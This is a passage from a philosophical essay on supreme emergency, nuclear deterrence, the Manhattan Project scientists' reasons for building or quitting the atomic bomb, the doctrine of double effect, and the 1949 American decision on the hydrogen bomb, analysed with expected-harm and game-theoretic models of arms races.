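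It is unclear what those people agreed to. According to Bunk's *Defeating Death Only with Death*, the British were evenly divided in October 1940 about bombing German civilians, but by April 1941, 55 per cent approved and 36 per cent disapproved. A 1941 poll that Walzer cites found that about three-quarters of people in some northern rural areas wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London, which had suffered far more bombing. In 1944 most people still believed the raids hit only military targets. Some philosophers think that the citizens of a democracy share the guilt when their leaders dirty their hands. Those who knew about the policy and approved of it probably do, but it's hard to see how people could have authorised raids they did not know about.

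### An emergency that does not end

In the next chapter of his book, Walzer applies the same idea to nuclear deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's cities. He writes that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." He thinks threatening cities is immoral but that governments may have to do it for now, because otherwise an enemy with nuclear weapons could blackmail or destroy them.

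This stretches his definition. He had said that a serious danger is not a supreme emergency unless it is also close. In the summer of 1940, the German army was across the Channel. Under nuclear deterrence, the danger on most days is that something may eventually go wrong. One could answer that a missile attack is always close because it would come with little warning. But then closeness would no longer distinguish an emergency from normal life, and the permission to bomb cities ended in 1942 because the danger was no longer close.

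Deterrence has one large advantage over bombing, which is that it kills nobody as long as it works. Walzer also emphasises that the people it threatens lead normal lives. Permission to keep making a threat is therefore much easier to defend than permission to keep burning cities.

Walzer sets no end date, but he says governments must look for other ways to keep the peace and must even take risks to reach them. He does not say how large the risks should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a similar condition for any leader who pleads necessity. A leader who inherits an unjust war may have to continue it for a time in order to end it well, but she must also try to change the policies that led to it, or her plea is not credible.

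An arms race makes this duty harder to fulfil, because each side's precautions create the other side's emergency. Britain's raids, by contrast, did not create the Nazi threat. In a race, a state builds a weapon because its rival might build one, which gives the rival the same reason to build. Walzer expects nuclear weapons to spread in roughly this way. Each state's weapons help to make true the other's claim that it has no choice. Neither can safely end the race alone, because mutual disarmament needs both states, while either can choose deterrence by itself.

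A permission meant to be temporary can perhaps cover a standing policy if the government has to justify it again at intervals. The government would have to show that the danger remains, that it has recently tried to find a way out and, in a race, that its own last step did not make the danger worse. It would have some justification if its rival had turned down a serious offer of mutual limits. If it had never made an offer, it would be much more like Churchill in July 1942, who kept to the original plan even though he could see other ways to win.

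## Building the atomic bomb before Germany

During the Second World War, scientists in the United States and Britain built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered, before the Allied bomb was finished. Nearly everyone on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build it, kept working, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had already left.

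The people on the project did similar work for very different reasons, so their case is a good way to examine whether a person's intentions, which the expected-harm test leaves out, affect what that person is permitted to do.

### The fear of a German bomb

The American effort grew out of *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which was dated 2 August and reached Roosevelt in mid-October, six weeks after war broke out in Europe. Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in uranium soon. He thought it conceivable, though much less certain, that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. A single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He ended by mentioning that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin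 were repeating some of the American work.

Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and find money for experiments, but he did not ask him to build a bomb. Finding out whether a weapon is possible is easier to justify than making it.

American physicists grew more afraid of Germany as they became more confident that a bomb would work. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and was assuming that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. The conclusion suited him because he wanted the American work to go faster. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more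 effort than they could spare and stopped treating it as a priority.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. He explained why he worked on the bomb in his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, August 1985). In a passage that Miller (2005) copied into a blog post, *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat wrote that he had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only if they had one too and threatened to retaliate. He never envisaged that they would use it, even against Germany.

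He did not reach this view easily. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, an October 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled asking his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein told him to follow his conscience but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat overcame his scruples only after Germany had overrun Poland. Other physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused altogether, according to *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of a biography of Rotblat.

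Rotblat was relying on deterrence, since an Allied bomb could not stop Germany from building its own. But the Allies kept their bomb secret, and a bomb cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Rotblat's plan would have worked only if Allied leaders had revealed the bomb in time and had then been willing not to use it, and he had no control over either decision.

### How the threat disappeared

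Over about eighteen months, the Allies gradually became more confident that Germany had no bomb.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, agrees that a German atomic attack is unlikely but will not rule it out |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, tells members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense |
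| October 1944 | Chadwick tells Rotblat that Germany is not working on a bomb |
| November 1944 | An Allied mission finds German research documents in Strasbourg |
| 24 December 1944 | Rotblat sails for Britain |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The Alsos mission followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear research. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the Strasbourg documents "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves still wanted more proof, and got it only when the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in spring 1945.

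Rotblat wrote in 1985 that it became evident towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In the interview with Sherwin, he said that Chadwick had told him this in October. Sherwin questioned the date, which is a month before the Strasbourg discovery, but Rotblat was sure of it. The date is plausible, since Chadwick led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project and British intelligence had reached the same conclusion nearly a year earlier.

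Rotblat had doubts before then. He arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in January 1944. When he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, he began to think Germany could not build a bomb in the middle of a war. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the 1985 essay, he describes a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944, at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt this was a betrayal. When he retold the story to Sherwin, he said Groves had called this only one purpose of the project. The later version is less damning, because Groves could have had that purpose and still been mainly worried about Germany.

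When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was going. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This was partly true, so he may have had more than one motive for leaving.

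### Two physicists and the doctrine of double effect

Imagine two physicists, Ames and Burke, who do identical calculations for the bomb in 1943. Ames wants to prevent Hitler from using an atomic bomb. Burke expects the project to make his career and gives little thought to Hitler. If it is permissible for Ames to do the work, is it permissible for Burke?

The best-known principle connecting permissibility with intention is the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology. It holds that harm foreseen as a side effect is easier to justify than the same harm intended as an end or a means. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, takes four conditions from the New Catholic Encyclopedia. An act with a good effect and a bad effect is permissible if:

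- the act itself is good or at least neutral;
- the agent does not aim at the bad effect but only accepts it;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- the good effect is large enough to compensate for the bad one.

In a standard example, a pilot bombs a munitions depot, knowing that the explosion will kill children in a nearby school. Another pilot bombs the same depot in order to kill the children and demoralise the enemy. According to the doctrine, the first raid may be permissible but the second is not.

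Roughley points out that the first pilot not only foresees the deaths but accepts them as part of what he chooses. Similarly, someone who drinks a lot of gin, knowing that she will probably have a hangover, accepts the hangover as part of what she chooses, although she is only aiming to get drunk. So defenders of the doctrine have to explain why aiming at a death is so much worse than knowingly accepting it.

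Roughley concludes that the third condition has to be about the agent's plan and so adds nothing to the second. Suppose the first pilot hopes to end the war by destroying the depot, but the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The deaths were then the means to peace, though he never planned it that way. It would be absurd to say that his raid was wrong because it ended the war in a way he didn't expect, but would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing.

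Ames seems to meet the conditions. He hopes nobody will ever use the bomb but accepts some risk that his own government will. One could object that deterrence depends on a threat to kill civilians, but this objection raises a separate question about conditional intentions.

More surprisingly, Burke also meets the second and third conditions, since he does not want anyone to die and nobody's death would help his career. The fourth is harder for him to meet, because a professorship cannot outweigh the danger of an atomic bomb. He acts wrongly if the doctrine counts only the good effects an agent aims at. But if it counts every good effect he foresees, his work is as easy to justify as Ames's, because it does just as much to deter Hitler.

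We have to imagine a physicist who clearly violates the doctrine. Cole, for example, does the same calculations because he hates Germans and hopes to see Berlin burn, so he resembles the second pilot. If his intention makes his work wrong, two people can do the same calculations for the same project, with the same results, and only one of them acts permissibly.

### The case against intention

Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd. *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019) quotes an objection by Judith Jarvis Thomson about a patient in such pain that death would be better for him. Only a lethal dose of morphine will relieve the pain. According to the doctrine, a doctor may inject it to relieve the pain but not to cause death. If the only available doctor would inject it to cause death, or cannot work out what she intends, the patient would have to go on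 suffering. Thomson thinks it cannot be right for his suffering to depend on the doctor's state of mind.

Frances Kamm has a different objection to the doctrine's treatment of the same case. Doctors may intentionally cause a patient temporary pain if nothing else will prevent a permanent coma. If death is sometimes the lesser harm for a patient, Kamm sees no reason to treat it differently from other lesser harms. Frugé notes that this argument is weaker for air raids, in which the people who die are not the ones who benefit. It would therefore be little help to Cole, but Thomson's objection might still help him. A project director who needed the calculations quickly would be unlikely to reject Cole for a slower physicist with better intentions.

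In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why intention seems to matter so much if it usually does not affect permissibility. When people decide what to do, they consider the facts for and against an act. When they judge someone afterwards, they also consider which facts moved that person. Those reasons affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of the act, which is the significance for others of that person having done it for those reasons. Germans would have good grounds to resent Cole in a way they would not resent Ames, even if both were entitled to do the work.

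Intentions also help predict what someone will do next. If Cole learned that the bomb would never be used, he might look for a way to change that. So his colleagues might be right to keep him away from decisions about targets, even if they were happy to use his calculations.

Scanlon allows some exceptions. Part of the value of a friend's hospital visit comes from her reason for coming, and it can be wrong for her to pretend to care. Work on a bomb has no obvious value of this kind.

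Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees that intentions never make an act right or wrong in themselves. They may show that the agent deserves blame or has a bad character, and they may matter indirectly, as a warning of harm to come. But he thinks the usual arguments that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility fail, including the one that it is odd to consult one's own intentions when deciding what to do. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that nobody has satisfactorily explained why a bad intention would make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

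### The defence of intention

In *The Ends of Harm* (2011), Victor Tadros argues that an act is permissible if a properly motivated person could choose it. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, because she can aim to save the five without intending the one person's death. She could not innocently push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, because she would be using him. If the bystander turns the trolley because she hates the man on the side track, Tadros thinks her intention makes the act wrong, although someone else could have done the same thing permissibly.

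In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen objects that this makes the hateful bystander as bad as a murderer, or even worse than the person who pushes the large man to save five. The bystander knows that she is saving five people and that she would be entitled to turn the trolley if she had better motives. Walen thinks she is exploiting a moral loophole, which is odious but not murder. He adds that hate crime laws increase the punishment for acts that are already crimes and do not make legal acts criminal.

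Tadros suggested to Walen that the hateful bystander's act is less serious because a well-motivated person could perform an act of that kind. But she shares with the well-motivated person only what she physically does and what it causes. Walen argues that if this makes her act less serious, the explanation is how the harm comes about, not her intention. Tadros could perhaps reply that both matter. He does not think that intention settles everything, and would allow someone to use and kill one innocent person to save a million.

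Jeff McMahan also defends the importance of intention in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009). He thinks that if intention doesn't matter, it is hard to explain why terrorism is worse than a military attack that kills as many civilians as a side effect. This is a serious consideration, but terrorists and soldiers usually also differ in what they do. A terrorist who wants to kill civilians picks a crowded target and a busy time of day, while a soldier who wants to destroy a factory can attack at night. The physicists at Los Alamos did the same calculations whatever their intentions were.

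William FitzPatrick tries to keep the doctrine without making permissibility depend on who is acting. On his version, as Frugé explains it, an act is permissible if it has a sufficient justification that a decent person could act on without intending harm. Cole may then do his calculations because Ames could have done them for good reasons. Frugé objects that if a possible good intention makes an act permissible, a possible bad one should make it impermissible. Most acts could be done with either intention, so they would be both permissible and impermissible. But the two are not obviously parallel, because justifying an act requires a sufficient reason, and that reason remains sufficient even if someone could also act on a bad one. FitzPatrick's version seems to give the right answer about 1943, that if the German threat justified the work, it justified it for all three men.

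Walen suggests another way intention might matter. He thinks it is wrong to act on an intention that would lead the agent, in foreseeable circumstances, to do something impermissible. Burke intends to work on the bomb for as long as it helps his career. Anyone could foresee in 1943 that Germany might fail to build a bomb or lose the war, and Burke's plan would keep him at work even then. If it would be wrong to continue at that point, there is already something wrong with his plan. Calling all his work in 1943 wrong seems too harsh, since he could still change his mind. But he ought to have decided in advance what would make him stop.

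### Working because there is a rival

A person can act because an action will have a certain effect without aiming at that effect. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), Kamm gives the example of a host who wants to give a party so that everyone can have fun, but would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. If she expected them to feel no debt, she would cancel the party rather than try to make them feel one. Kamm therefore adds a third category to double effect's distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects, and calls the result the doctrine of triple effect. She thinks that acting because of a bad effect can be permissible when aiming at it would not be. Markoč rejects both doctrines.

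Now suppose that Burke has more scruples. He still wants to build the bomb for his career, but he would think it wrong, and refuse, if he did not believe that it would help to deter Hitler. He works in order to get a professorship, but only because he believes the bomb will deter Hitler. Ames works in order to deter Hitler. If Hitler has no bomb and there is nothing to deter, both lose their reason to continue, although only Ames was trying to stop him.

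Before then, they would respond differently. If commandos could destroy the German laboratories, Ames would be delighted, since he would have what he wanted without an atomic bomb. The scrupulous Burke would be disappointed, because he needs the rival for his work to be permissible. Ames therefore has a strong reason to find out how far the Germans have got, but Burke has a reason not to ask. Burke might not lie about the evidence, but he would probably take longer to be convinced by it.

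Other people work because of a rival only in a weaker sense. The German programme might have made Roosevelt willing to pay for large laboratories, and a physicist might have joined because the money was there. The rival would then be part of the explanation for his work but not part of his justification for it. Kamm's distinction does not quite fit him, since it concerns the effects of an act and his work did not bring the German programme into existence. If the threat ended and the money continued, he would have no reason of his own to leave.

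### When the justification ran out

The expected-harm test can show why a justification based on a rival may lapse. Let p be the chance that Germany gets a bomb in time to use it, and s the share of that danger that an Allied bomb would remove. Having the bomb then reduces the chance of a German atomic attack by p × s, which corresponds to q − r in the first section. D is the harm such an attack would do, and C is the expected harm from building the Allied bomb, including the harm if Allied leaders use it. Building lowers expected harm only if

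C < p × s × D.

Suppose that C is 20, s is 0.5 and D is 1,000. If p is 0.3, building the bomb prevents 150 units of expected harm and causes 20. If p falls to 0.02, building it prevents only 10 and still causes 20. With these numbers, building it is no longer justified once p falls below 0.04, well before anyone is certain that there is no German bomb.

Groves, by contrast, wrote in January 1944 that the Allies could not safely disregard a German bomb until they had explained away every report pointing to one. This can be reasonable if D is large enough. With D at 100,000, building would pass the test even if p were only 0.0005. But an official who reasons this way will almost never find enough evidence to stop. He also has to assess the danger of his own weapon just as cautiously, which Groves was not inclined to do.

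Rotblat came closer to applying the test. In remarks in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he was unhappy working at Los Alamos but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project.

On the day after Germany surrendered, Ames, Burke and Cole could all have been doing exactly the same work as in 1943. If the German threat alone had made that work permissible, it was no longer permissible for any of them, including Ames, who had the best motives. Ames's intention should at least have made him more likely to notice that the justification had ended.

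At Los Alamos, however, scientists' intentions did not reliably predict who would stop. Rotblat thought that many of his colleagues had been motivated mainly by fear of Germany, yet they stayed. Before Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them may not have known what he knew, since Chadwick had told him things that most scientists did not hear. That cannot explain why they stayed after the surrender. Richard Feynman, a young American physicist there, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the German danger, but that it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He had got used to trying to make the bomb work, and he called his failure to remember his original reason immoral.

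So Scanlon's point about prediction needs a qualification. We can predict from a person's purpose when he will have reason to stop, but he also has to keep checking whether the purpose still applies. People absorbed in a difficult job may not do this. Rotblat did, perhaps because he had begun his own research on the bomb in Liverpool and felt particularly responsible for it. Groves's remark also made him think about what the bomb was for, as did his conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who feared an arms race between East and West.

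### The reasons for staying

Rotblat was not allowed to discuss his decision to leave after he announced it, but he asked colleagues why they stayed, both before then and long afterwards. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its further use once there was peace. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers. According to Rotblat, these groups together were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

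Robert Oppenheimer, who had recently stepped down as the laboratory's director, gave a similar list of motives on 2 November 1945 in a speech to his former colleagues, which Los Alamos republished in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He said that people had feared an enemy bomb and feared that the war could not be won without atomic weapons, though these fears had worn off a little as victory became certain. Some had been curious or had wanted an adventure. Some had thought the world ought to know that atomic weapons were possible and face the problem while everyone was sick of war. Others had thought the United States was the country where developing the bomb was least likely to end in disaster.

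Curiosity explains why people stayed but cannot justify making a weapon that might destroy cities. Fear for one's career is at most a weak excuse compared with the threats that some torturers faced. The other reasons are more serious, and a person may legitimately continue work for a different reason than the one he had for starting it. We can ask whether the new reason would have been good enough to start the work, and whether those who relied on it examined it before they continued.

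Ending the war with Japan was already a reason to build the bomb while Germany was still a threat. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, discussed use against Japan with Roosevelt in June 1943 and said that it would change the emphasis of the programme. Use against Japan also changed what the scientists had to justify. A bomb meant to deter a German bomb can succeed without being dropped, but Japan had no atomic bomb to deter, so the new plan required the United States to use one first. Walzer would reject that plan, as he rejected the later raids on Germany, if it meant killing civilians merely to win sooner. A consequentialist could accept it, but only after comparing it with other ways of ending the war. The scientists who put off the question until peacetime were relying on this justification without examining it.

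The argument for building the bomb before Germany did could not simply be applied to the Soviet Union either. In March 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally, and nobody at Groves's dinner table claimed that it was about to have a bomb. If Bohr was right about an arms race, an American bomb would provoke the Soviets by making them more eager to build their own. Anyone who wanted to keep working on the bomb because of the Soviet Union would have had to show that it would restrain the Soviets more than it alarmed them.

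The belief that the bomb was safest in American hands is a version of the worse-actor argument. It depends on someone else being likely to build a bomb soon, and by 1945 the Germans were not going to. It might have justified continued research in case another country tried, but it gave the scientists no reason to hurry. The wish to tell the world about atomic weapons did not require attacking a city, since a public test might have been enough.

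Oppenheimer said that he believed all these reasons and had probably given each of them himself at some time. But he said the real reason the scientists had built the bomb was that it was "an organic necessity", because scientists cannot stop such a thing. He thought it good to discover how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible. That reason would have applied equally if there had never been a German programme. Scientists who agreed with him would have carried on without any of the other reasons, which therefore look more like substitutes for a lost justification than new justifications.

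Glover hoped that one scientist's refusal might make it easier for the next to refuse. Rotblat's refusal could not have this effect, because he had to keep his reasons secret. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and most of them thought he was leaving because he was worried about his wife.

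## Deciding on the hydrogen bomb and giving up biological weapons

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American leaders had to decide whether to develop a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. They went ahead, largely because they expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Twenty years later, the United States faced a similar decision about its biological weapons and gave them up without waiting for other countries to do so.

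An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which can release far more energy.

### The advisers who said no

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. Robert Oppenheimer chaired this committee of scientific advisers. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none supported the plan (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

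The committee thought that the hydrogen bomb would probably work, and that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that would fuel the bomb, was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power was the difficulty of carrying it to the target. The committee expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to damage hundreds of square miles. Smaller versions seemed to have no economic advantage over ordinary atomic bombs, so the only use the committee could see for the hydrogen bomb was to destroy an area so large that a vast number of civilians would be living there.

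The advisers were not against nuclear weapons. In the same report they recommended making atomic bombs more suitable for the battlefield and asked for urgent studies of how to produce more material for them.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They thought the Super might become a weapon of genocide and that reasonable people everywhere would find its existence an intolerable threat. They wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it, and hoped this example would help limit how destructive wars became.

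Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel prizewinners, wrote a separate statement in stronger moral language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said that nobody who believed in human dignity could justify using it, even against an enemy's population. But they proposed only that the president tell the world it was wrong to begin such a programme and invite other nations to join a pledge not to. According to the report, the members in the minority wanted American restraint to depend on how the Soviet government responded.

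One can consistently call a weapon evil in itself and still let a rival's answer decide whether to build it, if using the weapon is always wrong but possessing it is not. A state might then build one to stop somebody else from using theirs. The majority did not need this distinction between use and possession, because they denied that the Super would be useful even for that purpose.

### The argument that the Soviet Union would build it anyway

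The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union could produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. If it did, they wrote, an American programme would not have deterred it, and the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. American scientists had just detected the first Soviet atomic test by analysing its fallout.

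These replies mainly challenge the assumption that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one, rather than the prediction that the Soviet Union would build one.

According to the article *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were sure that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to build the hydrogen bomb, and they wanted the United States to build it first. They told the defence secretary that the scientists had no business suggesting strategy. They also feared that Soviet leaders would take restraint for weakness and exploit it. Recent events made this easy to believe. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) mentions the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the communist advance in China. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, had argued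 more generally in a 1945 letter to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years.

President Truman seems to have heard of the hydrogen bomb only in early October 1949. He complained that the military establishment was blitzing him into it, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little doubt about what he would decide. The Atomic Energy Commission left the decision to him, saying in a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* that it could not finally resolve the question itself.

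On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible (letter, Papers of Harry S Truman). The same day, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman 1950), he told the public that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. United Nations talks on such a plan had been deadlocked for years, and Truman did not offer the Soviet Union the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

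Truman had ordered a feasibility study, but the advisers had warned that nobody could find out whether the Super would work without building one and exploding it. His own officials had a similar worry. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council review of strategy that he ordered along with the study, quotes an earlier document on whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions. The programme seems to have done so, since in early March, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

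### Would the Soviet Union have held back too?

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his human rights work, thought that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes a passage he wrote in 1989. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do and would never have given it up. In his view, they would have taken an American halt, temporary or permanent, either for a trick, which they would have avoided, or for a sign of stupidity or weakness, which they would have exploited.

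Gorelik agrees with Sakharov and thinks Teller judged the situation better than many of his colleagues did. The Independent's review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* also concludes that Soviet research was advancing under its own momentum.

Records that Russia released in the 1990s complicate this account. German Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, used them to date the Soviet government's decisions and found that several came soon after news of American work.

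| American step | What followed in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| Early theoretical work, which the spy Klaus Fuchs describes to a Soviet agent in March 1948 | In June 1948 the government orders feasibility studies and sets up a second team, including Sakharov |
| Truman's announcement, 31 January 1950 | On 26 February the government orders scientists to build the bomb |
| First large hydrogen device, tested on 1 November 1952 | On 2 December Beria demands every effort to finish the Soviet design |
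| A still more advanced test on 1 March 1954 | In March and April scientists discover how to build a bomb of the American type |

Fuchs's documents alarmed Moscow more than they should have. Goncharov writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that Soviet leaders saw the documents as direct evidence of potential major American advances. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* says the leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. But eighteen months later, the United States was still debating whether to begin such an effort.

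The Soviet orders of June 1948 were only to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. A conference a year later recommended next steps, but Beria made no new decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* says that a high-level committee took up the matter within four days.

This timing does not prove that Truman caused the Soviet decision. The first atomic test took up much of the programme's attention in 1949, and Sakharov had thought of a promising design, the Layer Cake, in the autumn of 1948. Stalin probably would not have left it undeveloped for long. But Sakharov knew more about the physics than about the leaders' deliberations, and Gorelik says that he never saw some of the most important documents. American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb without preventing it. A delay might still have mattered, because Stalin died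 in March 1953, but nobody can say whether his successors would have agreed to a ban.

Waiting also seems to have been safer than the Joint Chiefs feared. The Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, less than ten months after the first American hydrogen device, but it was a different and much less powerful design. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American ones until November 1955, so *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) puts the real gap at three years. York argued that the United States would have been secure even if the Soviet Union had got the Super first, because the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and had developed one with a force of 500 kilotons (500,000 tons of TNT).

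### Two kinds of race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such a race. Each side chooses whether to build without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each result is for one side.

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| I alone build | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
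| I alone refrain | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to be the only one with the weapon. Building gives a side a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the other builds. Since building is better whatever the other side does, both build and get 2, when both could have had 3. Knowing more about the rival would not help. The two sides would have to change the payoffs, perhaps with an agreement that punishes cheating, or expect to face the same choice so often that each could respond to the other's last move.

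In an assurance game, each side would rather that nobody had the weapon than be the only one to have it, so building it is the best choice only if the other side builds it too. Fermi and Rabi, who thought the Super endangered humanity as a whole, seem to have seen the race this way.

Let p be the chance that the other side refrains. A side that refrains gets 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is

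4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

A side that builds gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Refraining is better if 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is greater than one half. If p is 0.6, refraining gives 2.8 and building gives 2.6, while if p is 0.4, refraining gives 2.2 and building gives 2.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, refraining gives 1 + 2p and building gives 2 + 2p, so building is better by 1 however trustworthy the rival is.

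The threshold of one half depends on these particular payoffs. Let g be how much better it is to refrain than to build if the other side refrains, and d how much worse it is to refrain than to build if the other side builds. Refraining is better if

p > d/(g + d).

In the table, g and d are both 1. If being the only side without the weapon were a catastrophe, d might be 9, and a government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival would also go without it. If it were only a minor handicap, d might be 0.25, and anything over 20 per cent would be enough.

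Much of the disagreement in 1949 was about d. The Joint Chiefs thought it was large, while the committee's majority thought it was small because the United States could already retaliate with atomic bombs. The majority could therefore recommend unconditional restraint without trusting Stalin.

### How a prediction can make itself true

In an assurance game, "they will build it anyway" is a claim about how likely the other side is to refrain, and acting on the claim can change that likelihood. Suppose two governments each think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will refrain, so both refrain. Then one receives a misleading intelligence report, lowers its estimate to 40 per cent and starts building. The other notices and starts building as well. Officials who predicted a rival programme can now point to one, although neither government would have built the weapon if it had been confident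 that the other would refrain.

Political scientists call the wider problem the security dilemma. When a state arms to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up in more danger, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell from a state's weapons which it is planning. The hydrogen bomb meets both conditions, because it cannot shield anyone and a bomb for retaliation looks exactly like a bomb for a first strike.

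In an assessment that Gorelik quotes, the physicist Hans Bethe warned in May 1952 that if Americans publicly intensified their work on the hydrogen bomb, they would push the Russians even harder towards a weapon that Americans had every reason to dread. He doubted that Fuchs had helped the Russians much, since the design that now looked promising was almost the opposite of the one Fuchs knew. Teller replied that the main idea went back to a 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not, so the Russians might well be ahead.

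Each was partly right. Fuchs had passed on the idea of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, but the Soviet physicist who saw it missed its importance. One Soviet team worked until the end of 1953 on an earlier American design that could never have succeeded. After the American test of March 1954, Soviet scientists realised that a better design must exist and soon found it. Oppenheimer's majority had foreseen something like this when they wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was feasible. In terms of the expected-harm test, the American programme may have provoked the Soviets as well as alarming them.

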